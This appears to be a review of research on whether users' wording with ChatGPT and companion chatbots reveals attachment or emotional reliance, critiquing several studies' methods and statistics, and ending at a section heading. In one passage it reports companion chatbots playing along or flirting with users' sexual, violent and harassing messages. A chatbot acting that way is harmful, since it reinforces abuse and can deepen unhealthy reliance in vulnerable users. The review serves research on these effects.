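The lead author read 50 conversations and listed cues that a user might be treating ChatGPT as human (anthropomorphising it). GPT-4o, a language model, then checked every user message for these cues and found at least one cue in 22.5% of the messages.

| Cue | Share of flagged messages | Share of all user messages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| "You" or "your", referring to ChatGPT | 71.7% | 16.1% |
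| Politeness, such as "please" or "kindly" | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Greetings and other casual engagement | 13.4% | 3.0% |
| Slang, fillers or an informal tone | 7.5% | 1.7% |

Karnam and colleagues call the behaviour counted in the 22.5% "potentially" anthropomorphic. Most of the figure comes from the word "you", which is hard to avoid when asking for help in English, so it isn't a reliable measure of the share of messages in which users treat ChatGPT as a person.

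To check GPT-4o's labels, two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 262 turns, and a third settled their disagreements. The two agreed well on users' anthropomorphism, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). GPT-4o matched the final labels 82% of the time, but if 22.5% of the messages in the sample contained a cue, a program that never flagged anything would have been right 77.5% of the time. Separate figures for precision and recall would have been more informative.

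Two of the study's results suggest that the cues mostly don't reveal how people think of ChatGPT. The cues were about equally common across topics, although one would expect people to treat ChatGPT as more human when discussing their mental health than when asking for code. They also stayed between 20% and 30% of turns while companionship grew. From May 2024 to mid-2025, the share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% to nearly 70%, and companion turns rose from 5.7% to 9.1% of the average participant's total.

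The cues were more frequent in companion turns than when people used ChatGPT as an assistant or adviser, which is evidence in their favour. But GPT-4o assigned both the cue and companion labels, and a friendly, chatty message is likely to get both, so some of the overlap comes from the labelling itself. Role-play was also the most common topic in companion use, at 43.3%.

Researchers have a good reason to look for signs that users treat an AI as human-like, at least on companion apps. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which users who saw a companion AI as more human-like were also more attached to it. But calling an AI "you" is a very weak measure of how human it seems to the user. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30, and found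 people who were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. Such users might well call the chatbot "it", so that word isn't safe evidence that someone is unattached.

There is better evidence for "we" as a sign of closeness, since studies of couples have found that partners who say it more often tend to have better relationships. With a chatbot, however, "we" usually has a practical meaning, as in "can we fix the second paragraph?", and programmers write that way to tools they have no feelings about. Karnam and colleagues didn't include "we" among their cues, and no study seems to have tested it against attachment to an AI. Separately, researchers have linked first-person singular pronouns and emotion words to attachment anxiety.

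### Who is copying whom?

People who talk to each other tend to pick up each other's style, so a user's warm wording could be copied from the chatbot. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research on spoken assistants in which users shifted their style towards the assistant's. If the effect were strong with chatbots, a company could make its users seem more attached just by making the model chattier.

InVivoGPT offers a rough test of whether users copy ChatGPT's wording, because that wording became more human-like. GPT-4o labelled 47.1% of all ChatGPT's messages as containing human-like wording, including first-person pronouns, claims to feelings such as "I am glad", and remarks that build a relationship, such as "I am so sorry you are going through this". The share rose from 30% in mid-2024 to around 60% by the end of the period. Users' own cues hardly changed, so they can't have been copying ChatGPT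 much in the ways Karnam and colleagues measured.

This doesn't rule out copying. Users may have become more curt with practice, as they did in *Mind your manners*, which could have hidden an increase from copying. The cue list also had no separate category for affection, so if a user learned to write "I'm glad you're here" from ChatGPT, the phrase would only have added one to the count of "you".

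The evidence that chatbots copy users is much better. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They extracted the text with software, with about 90% accuracy, and scored every turn for eight emotions. Their main analysis covers the 17,822 conversations in which the user expressed at least one strong emotion.

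The chatbots tended to respond to an emotion by expressing the same one. The association was clear but modest, at 0.18 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and rose to 0.23 after strongly emotional messages. The chatbots also expressed more love and optimism than users did, and less anger and disgust. They tended to respond to sadness with sadness and some optimism.

The chatbots did not copy users' style. Users' most distinctive words included swear words and "kill", while the chatbots' included "smiles", "laughs" and "nods". The chatbots' use of function words, such as pronouns and articles, also didn't move closer to the user's at emotional moments. Elsweiler and colleagues cite newer research in which language models adapt their sentence structure to the user, so the result may depend on the model.

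Users sent sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content in 26.8% of the conversations. The chatbots played along or flirted in 60–70% of their replies to sexual and violent messages and in 45% of their replies to harassment. These reply figures are approximate because the classifier that sorted the replies agreed with human labels only 61% of the time.

People post screenshots they find funny, shocking or moving, so these conversations can't show how companion users normally write. Still, members of companion communities, where one would expect to find attached users, can be foul-mouthed with their chatbots. A marker based on courtesy would miss anyone who is both attached and rude. Chu and colleagues didn't measure attachment, so the number of such people is unknown.

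Their results also suggest that counts of affectionate words should exclude the chatbot's messages. A chatbot that says "I love you" may be mirroring the user's mood or adding warmth that the user never expressed.

### Names and relationship titles

Naming something marks it as an individual, and pet names and titles such as "partner" also describe a relationship with it. Researchers and critics often assume that naming an AI goes with attachment. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of test prompts on how models handle companionship, has a category for naming the assistant. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* warns that letting users customise a bot, including its name and gender, could lead to "severe attachment". Neither source tests the assumption on users.

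On companion apps, a name is weak evidence of attachment because naming the character is part of the product. Manoli and colleagues note that Replika's users can customise the name and specify the relationship, for example as friend or romantic partner. Counting names there would mostly show who had filled in the settings. Naming is more informative on a general-purpose assistant, where the idea has to come from the user. However, there appears to be no study comparing attachment between people who name such an assistant and people who don't. A simple survey could cover both naming and attachment.

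It matters who chose the name. "Hi Claude" uses the name Anthropic gave its product and is no more personal than "Hey Siri". Manufacturers' choices also influence other words, such as pronouns. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) examined how people wrote about voice assistants in online reviews and forums. Over 81% of users called Siri "her", and up to 76.5% called Alexa "her". For Google Assistant, which doesn't have a human name, 55% of the pronouns in one large set of reviews were "it" and 37% were "she" or "her". It seems unlikely that Siri users were so much more attached to their assistant than Google Assistant users were.

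Pet names also produce false positives. *Who's in Charge?* counts "buddy" as a sign of attachment, but many people call strangers "buddy", "mate" or "love", and "listen, sweetheart" usually introduces a complaint.

Titles have more supporting evidence. The HAABI survey linked them to much higher bonding scores. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users describe losing an AI companion, found a similar pattern. Users who regarded the AI as a partner, soulmate or family member expressed profound distress, and one described crying, while those who saw it more as a tool were frustrated about a disrupted service.

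As in the HAABI survey, the title and the feelings come from the same source here, and people grieving for a chatbot may give it grander titles than they did before. A stronger test would check whether titles used in ordinary chats predict distress at a later loss.

### Love, miss and need

The verbs "miss", "need" and "love" come closest to expressing what researchers want to know. "I missed you" describes a reaction to separation, which the HAABI scale also covers. "I need you" is closer to reliance, while "I love you" expresses affection but indicates neither reliance nor a reaction to separation.

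All three verbs also have everyday uses unrelated to affection. Even a rule that looked for the verb together with "you" would wrongly count "you missed the second question" and "I need you to fix the formatting", so a classifier needs to establish that the feeling is directed at the AI.

A measure of emotional reliance also needs to rule out role-play. Role-play and romantic or sexual exchanges were the two main themes in the conversations that Chu and colleagues collected. Even users who speak in their own voice may not mean the words literally, as in "I love you, you've just saved my job". It is often impossible to tell from a single message whether the user is serious, but repeated statements over several weeks, outside any role-play, are much harder to dismiss.

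### Ranking the markers

Relationship titles have the most direct evidence, though it is weak. Sincere statements of missing the AI come next because their meaning matches part of the definition of attachment. "Need" and "love" follow because they match it less well. Names for a general-purpose assistant, apologies for an absence and final goodbyes are plausible markers, but nobody seems to have tested them. Ordinary greetings and "we" are also untested, and are less promising because they have so many other causes. "Please", "thank you" and "you" come last because there is evidence against them. People are polite to machines they have only just met, and the cues in InVivoGPT didn't increase as companion use did.

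An invented message to a general-purpose assistant illustrates this ranking: "Morning, Juno! Sorry I vanished last week. I missed you. Could we look at my cover letter again, please? I love the last version. Thank you!"

| Wording | Coding by hand |
|---|---|
| "I missed you" | Probable sign of attachment, if the user means it and isn't role-playing |
| "Juno" | Possible sign, if the user chose the name |
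| "Sorry I vanished last week" | Possible sign, because it treats the assistant as having waited |
| "Morning" | Ordinary greeting |
| "Could we" | Shared task |
| "please", "Thank you" | Courtesy |
| "I love the last version" | Not counted, because the user loves the letter |

The message contains three of the four InVivoGPT cues, but it would contain the same three without the name, the apology and "I missed you". Searching for the words "love" and "miss" would produce two hits, one of them correct. Coding by hand leaves one probable and two possible signs of attachment. The message shows no sign of emotional reliance, since the user asks only for help with a cover letter.

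## Do anxiously attached people write to ChatGPT differently?

On average they do, but only slightly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, compared young adults' ChatGPT messages with their answers to a questionnaire about romantic partners. Participants with more attachment anxiety used emotional words and forms of "I" more often, but attachment anxiety is not the same as attachment to ChatGPT.

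### The questionnaire and the chats

Wang and colleagues recruited 510 people aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. All had used ChatGPT at least ten times in the previous two weeks. The analysis covers the 168 who completed both parts of the survey. Of these, 105 supplied a chat history that was long enough and mainly in English.

The questionnaire was the short form of the Experiences in Close Relationships Scale (ECR-SF). Six items, such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner", measure attachment anxiety. The other six, such as "I am nervous when partners get too close to me", measure attachment avoidance, or discomfort with closeness. None of the items mentions AI. The alphas were 0.70 for anxiety and 0.69 for avoidance, which is acceptable but means the scores contain a fair amount of random error.

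The researchers analysed only messages of fewer than 20 words, to keep out pasted essays and code. That left 19,930 messages, or about 190 per person. The paper gives their mean length as 19.4, which can't be a number of words if none had more than 19. The researchers scored the messages with LIWC, the word-counting program, and averaged the scores for each person so that heavy users didn't dominate the results.

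### Which words went with attachment anxiety

Researchers usually accept a correlation if its p-value, the probability of getting one at least that large by chance alone, is below 0.05. In 46 tests of word categories, about two correlations should meet that threshold even if wording and attachment are unrelated, but 15 met it for attachment anxiety.

Wang and colleagues then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/46. The seventh smallest was 0.006, under its limit of 0.0076, but the eighth was 0.015, over its limit of 0.0087, so seven categories passed.

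| Word category | Correlation with anxiety | Correlation with avoidance | Passed for anxiety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emotion words | 0.31 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Affiliation ("we", "help") | 0.30 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Negative emotion ("bad", "hurt") | 0.29 | 0.07 | Yes |
| First-person singular ("I", "my") | 0.28 | −0.01 | Yes |
| Future focus ("will", "going to") | 0.28 | 0.06 | Yes |
| Positive tone ("good", "well") | 0.28 | 0.04 | Yes |
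| All social words | 0.27 | 0.03 | Yes |
| Analytical thinking | −0.24 | −0.03 | No |
| "We", "our", "us" | 0.23 | 0.08 | No |
| "You", "your" | 0.22 | 0.03 | No |

These seven results amount to fewer than seven separate findings because the categories overlap. "Hurt" counts as both a negative word and an emotion word, and "we" counts as both an affiliation word and a social word. According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the affiliation list is meant to reflect a need to connect with others. But it includes "help", so a student who writes "help me with question 3" also scores on it.

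It is also unclear how many tests the correction should have covered. The researchers extracted 80 LIWC markers but corrected for 46 tests, which is legitimate if they chose the 46 before looking at the results. If they had also tested the other 34 and found nothing, the corrected p-values of the seven significant markers would have risen from about 0.04 to between 0.06 and 0.07, and none would have remained significant.

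Polite wording was a weak indicator here too. LIWC's category for polite words correlated with anxiety at only 0.20, and this correlation, like those for "we" and "you", was not significant after the correction.

None of the 46 word categories was significantly related to avoidance after correction. Before correction, only one, the pronoun "they", had a p-value below 0.05, which is fewer than expected by chance. Perhaps people who dislike closeness show it by leaving things out, which a word count can't detect. Neither anxiety nor avoidance was related to how many messages people sent, and the main results for anxiety held when the researchers controlled for message count.

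### How much a correlation of 0.31 tells us about one person

Squaring 0.31 gives 0.096, so emotion words account for about 10% of the variation in attachment anxiety. Guessing each user's anxiety score from their emotion words would produce errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average score for everyone.

Suppose a researcher has 400 users and flags the 100 who use the most emotion words to try to find the 100 most anxious. If the two scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and their relationship is linear), about 39 of those flagged will be among the 100 most anxious, compared with 25 if the researcher picked users at random. The researcher will miss the other 61 most anxious users, so precision and recall are both about 39%.

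This estimate is uncertain. With 105 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.13 to 0.47, which corresponds to between 30 and 47 correct flags. The correlation is weak partly because the questionnaire measures anxiety imperfectly, and an error-free measure would raise it to about 0.37. Wang and colleagues say that they found associations across a group and have not shown that anyone can infer an individual's attachment style. They still see a privacy risk, because users could reveal their attachment style without meaning to.

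### Different style or different subjects?

Wang and colleagues suggest that attachment anxiety shows in how users write, even when they are asking about homework. To see what people were asking, they took ten messages from each of ten users in the top quarter for anxiety and ten users in the top quarter for avoidance, leaving out anyone in the top quarter for both.

| Purpose of message | High anxiety | High avoidance |
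|---|---|---|
| Homework, writing and technical help | 59% | 77% |
| Information | 15% | 11% |
| Practical guidance | 13% | 5% |
| Self-expression | 13% | 7% |

Requests for information or for help with homework and similar tasks made up 74% of the anxious group's messages and 88% of the avoidant group's. But anxious users don't necessarily write such requests differently. The researchers calculated the correlations from all of a person's short messages together, and a few personal messages could account for the whole difference.

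Two users could write in the same style, with emotion words making up 2% of their homework requests and 10% of their personal messages. If 13% of the first user's messages are personal and only 3% of the second's are, their overall averages for emotion words will be 3.0% and 2.2%. The first user will seem to write more emotionally, although the two differ only in how often they bring up personal matters.

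One of the anxious group's messages was "i miss my ex and i can't sleep because of it". Three of its 11 words (27%) are first-person singular pronouns. A coding question from the same group, "how do I write code that calculates the number of rows for each matrix", has one such pronoun in 14 words (7%). The message about the ex also contains "miss", but the word refers to the ex, not ChatGPT.

Earlier research also suggests that the topic matters. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) combined data on 4,754 people from six laboratories and found a link between depression and saying "I" in every setting except impersonal writing. *Me, myself, and I* found that people's use of "I" was correlated with symptoms of depression and anxiety when they recalled bad memories but not when they recalled good ones. Homework requests are highly impersonal, so they probably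 contribute little to the effect.

Wang and colleagues could check this by recalculating the correlations for homework messages alone. Even then, some of the words would not be the user's own, because a 20-word limit lets short pasted questions through. One sampled message begins "Explain what is meant by 'forms of government'", which reads like an exam question.

The limit may also have removed the most revealing messages, because describing a breakup or a panic attack often takes more than 19 words. If anxious users write more of these long messages than others do, the true correlations could be larger than the published ones.

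### Fear of losing a partner is not a bond with ChatGPT

The study does not measure attachment to ChatGPT, which researchers can measure separately from attachment anxiety. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey of 504 Chinese adults that used different questionnaires for attachment anxiety, emotional attachment to the AI and problematic use.

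Wang and colleagues asked three questions about emotional engagement that come close to measuring emotional reliance, including whether participants agreed that "I feel emotionally understood when interacting with ChatGPT". About 39% of participants agreed that they found it easier to share personal struggles with ChatGPT than with people, and scores on the three questions correlated with attachment anxiety at 0.40. Anxious participants also trusted ChatGPT's information more. These results make it plausible that anxious people rely on ChatGPT more for emotional support, although both attachment anxiety and emotional engagement were self-reported. The appeal may not be limited to anxious people. In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven students and found that those with different attachment styles all valued ChatGPT as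 a low-risk place to discuss feelings.

However, Wang and colleagues report only how wording relates to attachment anxiety, not to emotional engagement. If wording and engagement were connected only through attachment anxiety, the correlation between them would be about 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.12, and wording would account for less than 2% of the variation in engagement. The actual correlation could be higher, because people who find ChatGPT comforting presumably tell it more about their feelings whatever their attachment style. The researchers could calculate it from the data they already have.

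The evidence on dependence is weaker. The paper's introduction says that anxious users show "increased dependence", but the only relevant question was whether participants worried about relying too heavily on ChatGPT for tasks, and attachment anxiety did not significantly predict the answers. This question leaves out reliance for comfort, and it measures worry instead of reliance itself. Someone who needs ChatGPT every evening but isn't worried about it would answer "no". The result therefore doesn't show whether anxious users are more dependent than others.

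Participants filled in the ECR-SF once, while their chats covered between three months and three years. Someone who has just been through a breakup may both score higher on fear of abandonment and write sad messages about it, in which case their wording would reflect recent distress as much as a lasting trait.

### Pronouns and emotion words in earlier research

Psychologists have studied the word "I" mostly in connection with depression, and the correlations are small. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 results, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found a correlation of 0.13. The six-laboratory analysis found 0.10 and concluded that "I" is a sign of general proneness to distress rather than of depression in particular. *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) reviewed fewer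 participants and found the highest correlation, 0.19.

Wang and colleagues' correlation of 0.28 is well above all three. Attachment anxiety may show more in people's wording than depression does, but chance probably explains a good part of the gap. In a sample of 105, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.26 to remain significant after the correction, so if the true value were 0.15, the study could have reported it as significant only by overestimating it. A larger study would probably find smaller correlations, and at 0.15 only about 31 of the 100 flags in the earlier example would be right.

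Tølbøll found that people with more severe depression used fewer positive words (−0.21), whereas anxiously attached ChatGPT users used more. These users also expressed more negative feelings, mentioned people more and wrote less formal analysis, so the overall pattern looks more like a chatty, personal way of writing than a sign of depression.

Emotion words are also a poor guide to what someone feels at the time. For *The Language of Well-Being*, Sun, Kern and colleagues (2020) had 185 people wear a small audio recorder and report their emotions four times a day for a week. They found no significant association between the participants' reported emotions and LIWC's emotion scores for their speech.

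*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (2022) examined personality more broadly, combining 31 samples totaling 85,724 people. For each of the five main personality traits, the strongest correlation with any word category was between 0.08 and 0.14. Together, 52 categories explained about 5% of the variation in how people rated themselves and 38.5% of the variation in how observers rated them. Word counts seem to reflect how writers come across to others much better than how they see themselves, which is what the ECR-SF measures.

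Studies of attachment have not found a consistent set of word markers. *My tweets bring all the traits to the yard* (2020), a study of Twitter users, linked attachment anxiety to filler words such as "you know", words about physical feeling, religious words and a self-revealing style, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.17. None of these is among the seven categories that passed in the ChatGPT study. Avoidance showed no link to wording in ChatGPT messages, but Medical Xpress (2019) reported research by William Dunlop and colleagues in which pronouns gave some indication of avoidance when people told stories about their love lives. Markers found in one kind of writing may therefore not apply to another.

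Combining many words into one prediction can help, but the benefit is easy to overestimate. *Using language to detect and change attachment style* describes a formula that sorted interviews with married couples into three attachment styles. It was right for 82% of cases when the researcher fitted it, but for only 50% when the researcher applied the resulting equations, and 58% when judged against a questionnaire.

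Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained a small language model on 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people to sort users into three levels of each personality trait. Its accuracy reached 61% at best (Desmarais, 2026, *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*) and improved with longer histories. For extraversion, it beat the baseline by 44% in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, which means it was right about 48% of the time if the baseline was one in three. Cögendez and colleagues did not test attachment anxiety, but emotional stability, a related trait, was among those the model predicted best.

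## What did OpenAI and MIT find when they compared users' messages with their survey answers?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy users who considered ChatGPT a friend used affectionate language with it more often than those who didn't. It also describes a separate trial in which lonelier participants used more emotional language, but emotional language showed no similar link to emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

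The project asked people about ChatGPT itself, whereas the research on attachment anxiety asked about romantic partners. OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers, analysed conversations on the company's platform and ran the trial with the MIT Media Lab, so the company was studying its own product. Outsiders can't repeat the platform analysis because only OpenAI holds the conversations, but they can check what the classifiers count because OpenAI published the prompts.

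### How EmoClassifiersV1 works

EmoClassifiersV1, the project's main tool, is a set of 25 classifiers, each with its own prompt for a language model. Five of them assess a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 detect narrower cues: 12 in the user's messages, six in ChatGPT's messages, and two in an exchange between the user and ChatGPT.

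The program runs the five broad classifiers first. Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more of them, and the program runs it only if at least one of those broad classifiers returns a "yes". Otherwise the program records the cue as absent. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but an affectionate remark can go uncounted if the rest of the conversation is about a spreadsheet.

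The prompt for affectionate language, for example, includes the question "Is affectionate or appreciative language used towards the chatbot?" and gives "Thank you for being here" and "You're a great friend" as examples. The model receives the earlier messages as context but must judge only the last one, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Under the general instructions, it must ignore any story or image description that the user wants help with. The instructions don't mention role-play in which the user speaks as a character.

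Some of the definitions are loose. "Appreciative" language could include ordinary thanks, which are a poor sign of attachment. The classifier for distress at ChatGPT's unavailability also covers frustration when the chatbot doesn't do what the user wanted, so a complaint about a wrong answer could count as a sign of dependency. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples but did not publish its precision or recall. They regard the results as describing general patterns, not as accurate labels for individual conversations.

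### Why long conversations produce more false alarms

In the trial, the program checked each message separately and marked the whole conversation as positive if any message contained the cue. If it wrongly flagged 1% of messages, a conversation with ten messages would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and one with 100 messages would have about a 63% chance. The heaviest users tended to have longer conversations, so length alone would make them look more emotional.

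Phang and colleagues tried a correction for this. For a conversation of *N* messages, *m* of them positive, they calculated the chance of finding at least one positive message in a random sample of *K*:

adjusted score = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

Here C(*N*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* messages from *N*. If one message in 40 is positive and *K* is 10, the conversation scores 0.25 instead of 1. If four are positive, it scores 0.70. The general pattern remained after the correction, but the heaviest users' scores fell relative to everyone else's. The main results use the uncorrected scores.

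For the platform analysis, the model instead read each conversation as a whole, so false alarms don't accumulate with each message, although a long conversation still gives the model more text to flag. This means activation rates from the platform and the trial are not directly comparable.

The researchers later wrote a larger set of 53 classifiers, EmoClassifiersV2, which has no gates. It covers several of the more promising markers, including users' pet names for the chatbot, sadness at its absence and statements of friendship. It also covers excessive apologies, which appeared in fewer than 1% of conversations in every condition of the trial. The researchers ran this set only on the trial data and broke the results down by task, mode and time spent, but not by participants' questionnaire scores. The results therefore don't show whether these more specific markers are associated with dependence.

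### A small share of users produced most of the emotional language

The platform analysis covered more than 3 million conversations and involved about 36 million classifications. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the project's public summary, reports nearly 40 million "interactions", which probably means classifications.

All these conversations took place in Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and the researchers ran the classifiers on transcripts. The results therefore reflect how people speak to ChatGPT, which may be more sociable than how they type. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers activated three to ten times as often in voice as in text.

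The researchers compared heavy users of voice mode with a control group, a random sample of people who used voice mode. They counted people as heavy users once they had ranked among the day's top 1,000 senders of voice messages, and followed all their voice conversations from then on. Heavy users had higher activation rates on all the classifiers, sometimes more than twice as high.

The researchers looked at about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English and found that emotional language was very unevenly spread even among them. For most classifiers, the typical user showed the cue in under 1% of conversations or never. Only users in the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the top tenth for affectionate language may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking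 support.

An average can be misleading when the spread is this uneven. If 5% of users show a cue in 60% of their conversations and everyone else shows it in 0.5%, the average is about 3.5%, which is far from either group's rate. A researcher looking for emotional reliance would learn more from how often each person shows a cue than from the platform-wide average.

The researchers also tracked activation rates over time in users who were active on at least 14 days. Most users' rates stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. Some of the decline may be an artefact, because people entered the study on an unusually busy day and would tend to return to normal afterwards. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the increases came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in users' lives.

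### Did people who called ChatGPT a friend talk to it differently?

In mid-November 2024 a pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited users from both groups to answer 11 questions. The survey drew 4,076 replies, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from the control group. Voice mode was at first available only in the phone app, so the survey missed people who never used the website, and answering was optional for those who saw the pop-up.

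The two groups gave fairly similar answers, though they used ChatGPT very differently. Phang and colleagues report that 42.3% of heavy users agreed or strongly agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend, compared with 32.3% of the control group. Far more people in both groups said they would be upset to lose access for a time (64.5% of heavy users and 61.6% of the control group).

The researchers compared survey answers with conversations for about 400 heavy users who had enough conversations in English. This was the project's most direct test of whether users' wording agrees with an independent measure. The table gives the average share of conversations in which each classifier detected its cue.

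| Cue | Whose words | Strongly disagree that ChatGPT is a friend | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of loneliness (a gate) | Whole conversation | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| Affectionate language | User | 15.0% | 26.6% |
| Seeking support | User | 10.8% | 21.4% |
| Treating ChatGPT as having human qualities | User | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Trust in ChatGPT's support | User | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| Looking forward to the next conversation | User | 2.8% | 7.4% |
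| Preferring ChatGPT to people | User | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pet names | ChatGPT | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| Relationship titles | Both | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The more strongly users agreed that ChatGPT was a friend, the more of their conversations contained affectionate language (15.0% for "strongly disagree", then 17.2%, 20.3%, 24.6%, and 26.6% for "strongly agree"). This steady rise is good evidence that affectionate language is related to how people see ChatGPT. But users who strongly disagreed still used it in about one in seven conversations. If a researcher mixed equal numbers of conversations from the two extreme groups and randomly picked one containing affectionate language, the chance that it came from someone who strongly agreed would be 26.6 / (26.6 + 15.0), or 64%, compared with 50% for a guess.

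More explicit remarks distinguished the groups better. By the same calculation, a conversation in which the user says they prefer ChatGPT to people has an 83% chance of coming from the group that strongly agreed. However, about 95% of that group's conversations contained no such remark, so a search for them would have high precision in this comparison but very low recall when applied to single conversations.

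Pet names show the most striking increase, but they are not evidence about users' wording, because the classifier checks whether ChatGPT called the user something like "honey" or "sweetie". The user may have asked for this, or ChatGPT may have picked up the tone of the conversation. In either case, the pet names would be informative about the relationship, but a researcher who had only the user's messages would not see them.

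A few people could also account for the increase in pet names. The average share of a user's conversations in which ChatGPT used a pet name was 4.2% among those who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend and 11.2% among those who strongly agreed. If the second group had about 66 people, as heavy users' answers to the full survey suggest, seven or eight whom ChatGPT called by a pet name in every conversation would be enough to produce the higher average.

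The loneliness gate's activation rate is a poor estimate of how many users are lonely. The gate found signs of loneliness in more than half the conversations even of people who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend. It seems more likely that the classifier is too lenient than that so many conversations expressed isolation. This leniency does little harm to the other results, because the narrower classifiers still check for their own cues.

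Phang and colleagues report averages and standard errors for these comparisons but no correlations, so it is unclear how strong the link is across individuals. As in the study of attachment anxiety, some of the difference may come from what people talked about rather than how they said it.

### Losing ChatGPT's personality and losing access

Affectionate language followed some survey answers much more closely than others, as the results from Phang and colleagues show.

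| Survey statement | Affectionate language: strongly disagree → strongly agree | Seeking support: strongly disagree → strongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| I would be upset if ChatGPT's "personality" changed significantly | 15.9% → 28.5% | 8.4% → 26.1% |
| ChatGPT has supported me in difficult situations | 13.8% → 26.6% | 11.7% → 26.4% |
| ChatGPT is more comfortable than talking face to face | 20.3% → 22.5% | 11.0% → 25.5% |
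| I would be upset to lose access for a time | 17.0% → 20.7% | 7.7% → 17.7% |

Affectionate language rose steeply with users' distress at a change in ChatGPT's personality, but hardly at all with distress at losing access. Someone who uses ChatGPT only for work could be very upset to lose access, much as they would be if their email stopped working. A change of personality leaves the service in place, so being upset by it suggests a bond with a particular character. The difference between the two results is probably the study's best evidence that affectionate language reflects attachment.

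Requests for support appear to increase with both kinds of distress, but for distress about losing access, almost the entire increase is between "strongly disagree" (7.7%) and "disagree" (16.1%). From "disagree" onward, the rate stays between 14% and 18%. Only about 7% of heavy users strongly disagreed, so the 7.7% figure is probably based on fewer than 30 people.

As with the other questionnaires, these answers are predictions of distress, not reactions to a real loss.

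### The 28-day trial

The trial examined dependence more closely, because participants filled in full questionnaires and consented to having their conversations analyzed. Fang and colleagues, who report its outcomes, enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 completed the study. Participants received $100 for using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a voice with a formal and neutral personality, and a voice with a warm and engaging one. Some participants could talk about anything they liked, while others received a daily prompt on either a personal topic, such as what they were grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as remote work.

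On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Neither change is strong evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because the trial had no control group of people who didn't use a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, with more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The effect on dependence was small. A participant whose daily time was one standard deviation above average scored about 0.11 points higher on a five-point scale. Participants chose how long to continue beyond the five minutes, so longer use may have been a result of growing dependence rather than its cause.

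The differences between the nine conditions are less certain. One regression associates both voices with less dependence than text, and personal topics with less dependence than open-ended conversation. But it appears to count each participant five times, because its 4,896 degrees of freedom (rows of data minus estimated coefficients) imply 4,905 rows, five for each of the 981 participants. Treating repeated rows as separate people makes chance differences look significant. A second model, which allows for repeated measurements, found no significant effect of mode or topic on dependence. Daily time remained significant in both models.

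### What made participants' language more emotional?

Participants randomly assigned personal prompts triggered more classifiers than the others, as expected, since the prompts asked them to talk about themselves. Yet they did not become more dependent than participants in open-ended conversations, and in the first regression they were slightly less dependent. At least when someone else chooses the subject, people can use more emotional language without becoming more dependent.

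Fang and colleagues calculated the share of individual messages that contained each cue, so that one message could not mark a long conversation as positive. By this measure, text conversations contained more emotional cues than conversations with either voice, the opposite of the result on the platform. The most common cues from users who typed were sharing problems, seeking support and trying to relieve loneliness. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, especially in public places.

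If voice itself made people more emotional, the trial should have shown it. People who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice when they can, which would explain the high rates on the platform. A company that compared voice and text users without an experiment could easily conclude that its voice feature causes attachment.

The trial also tested whether users copy a chatbot's warmth. The engaging voice expressed more affection and other emotional cues than the neutral voice, but Phang and colleagues found no matching increase in users' own cues. This agrees with the donated ChatGPT histories, in which users' human-like wording stayed level while ChatGPT's increased. Users do not seem to be just copying the product's warmth, which is reassuring for researchers who want to use affectionate wording as a marker of emotional reliance.

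### Emotional language followed loneliness but not dependence

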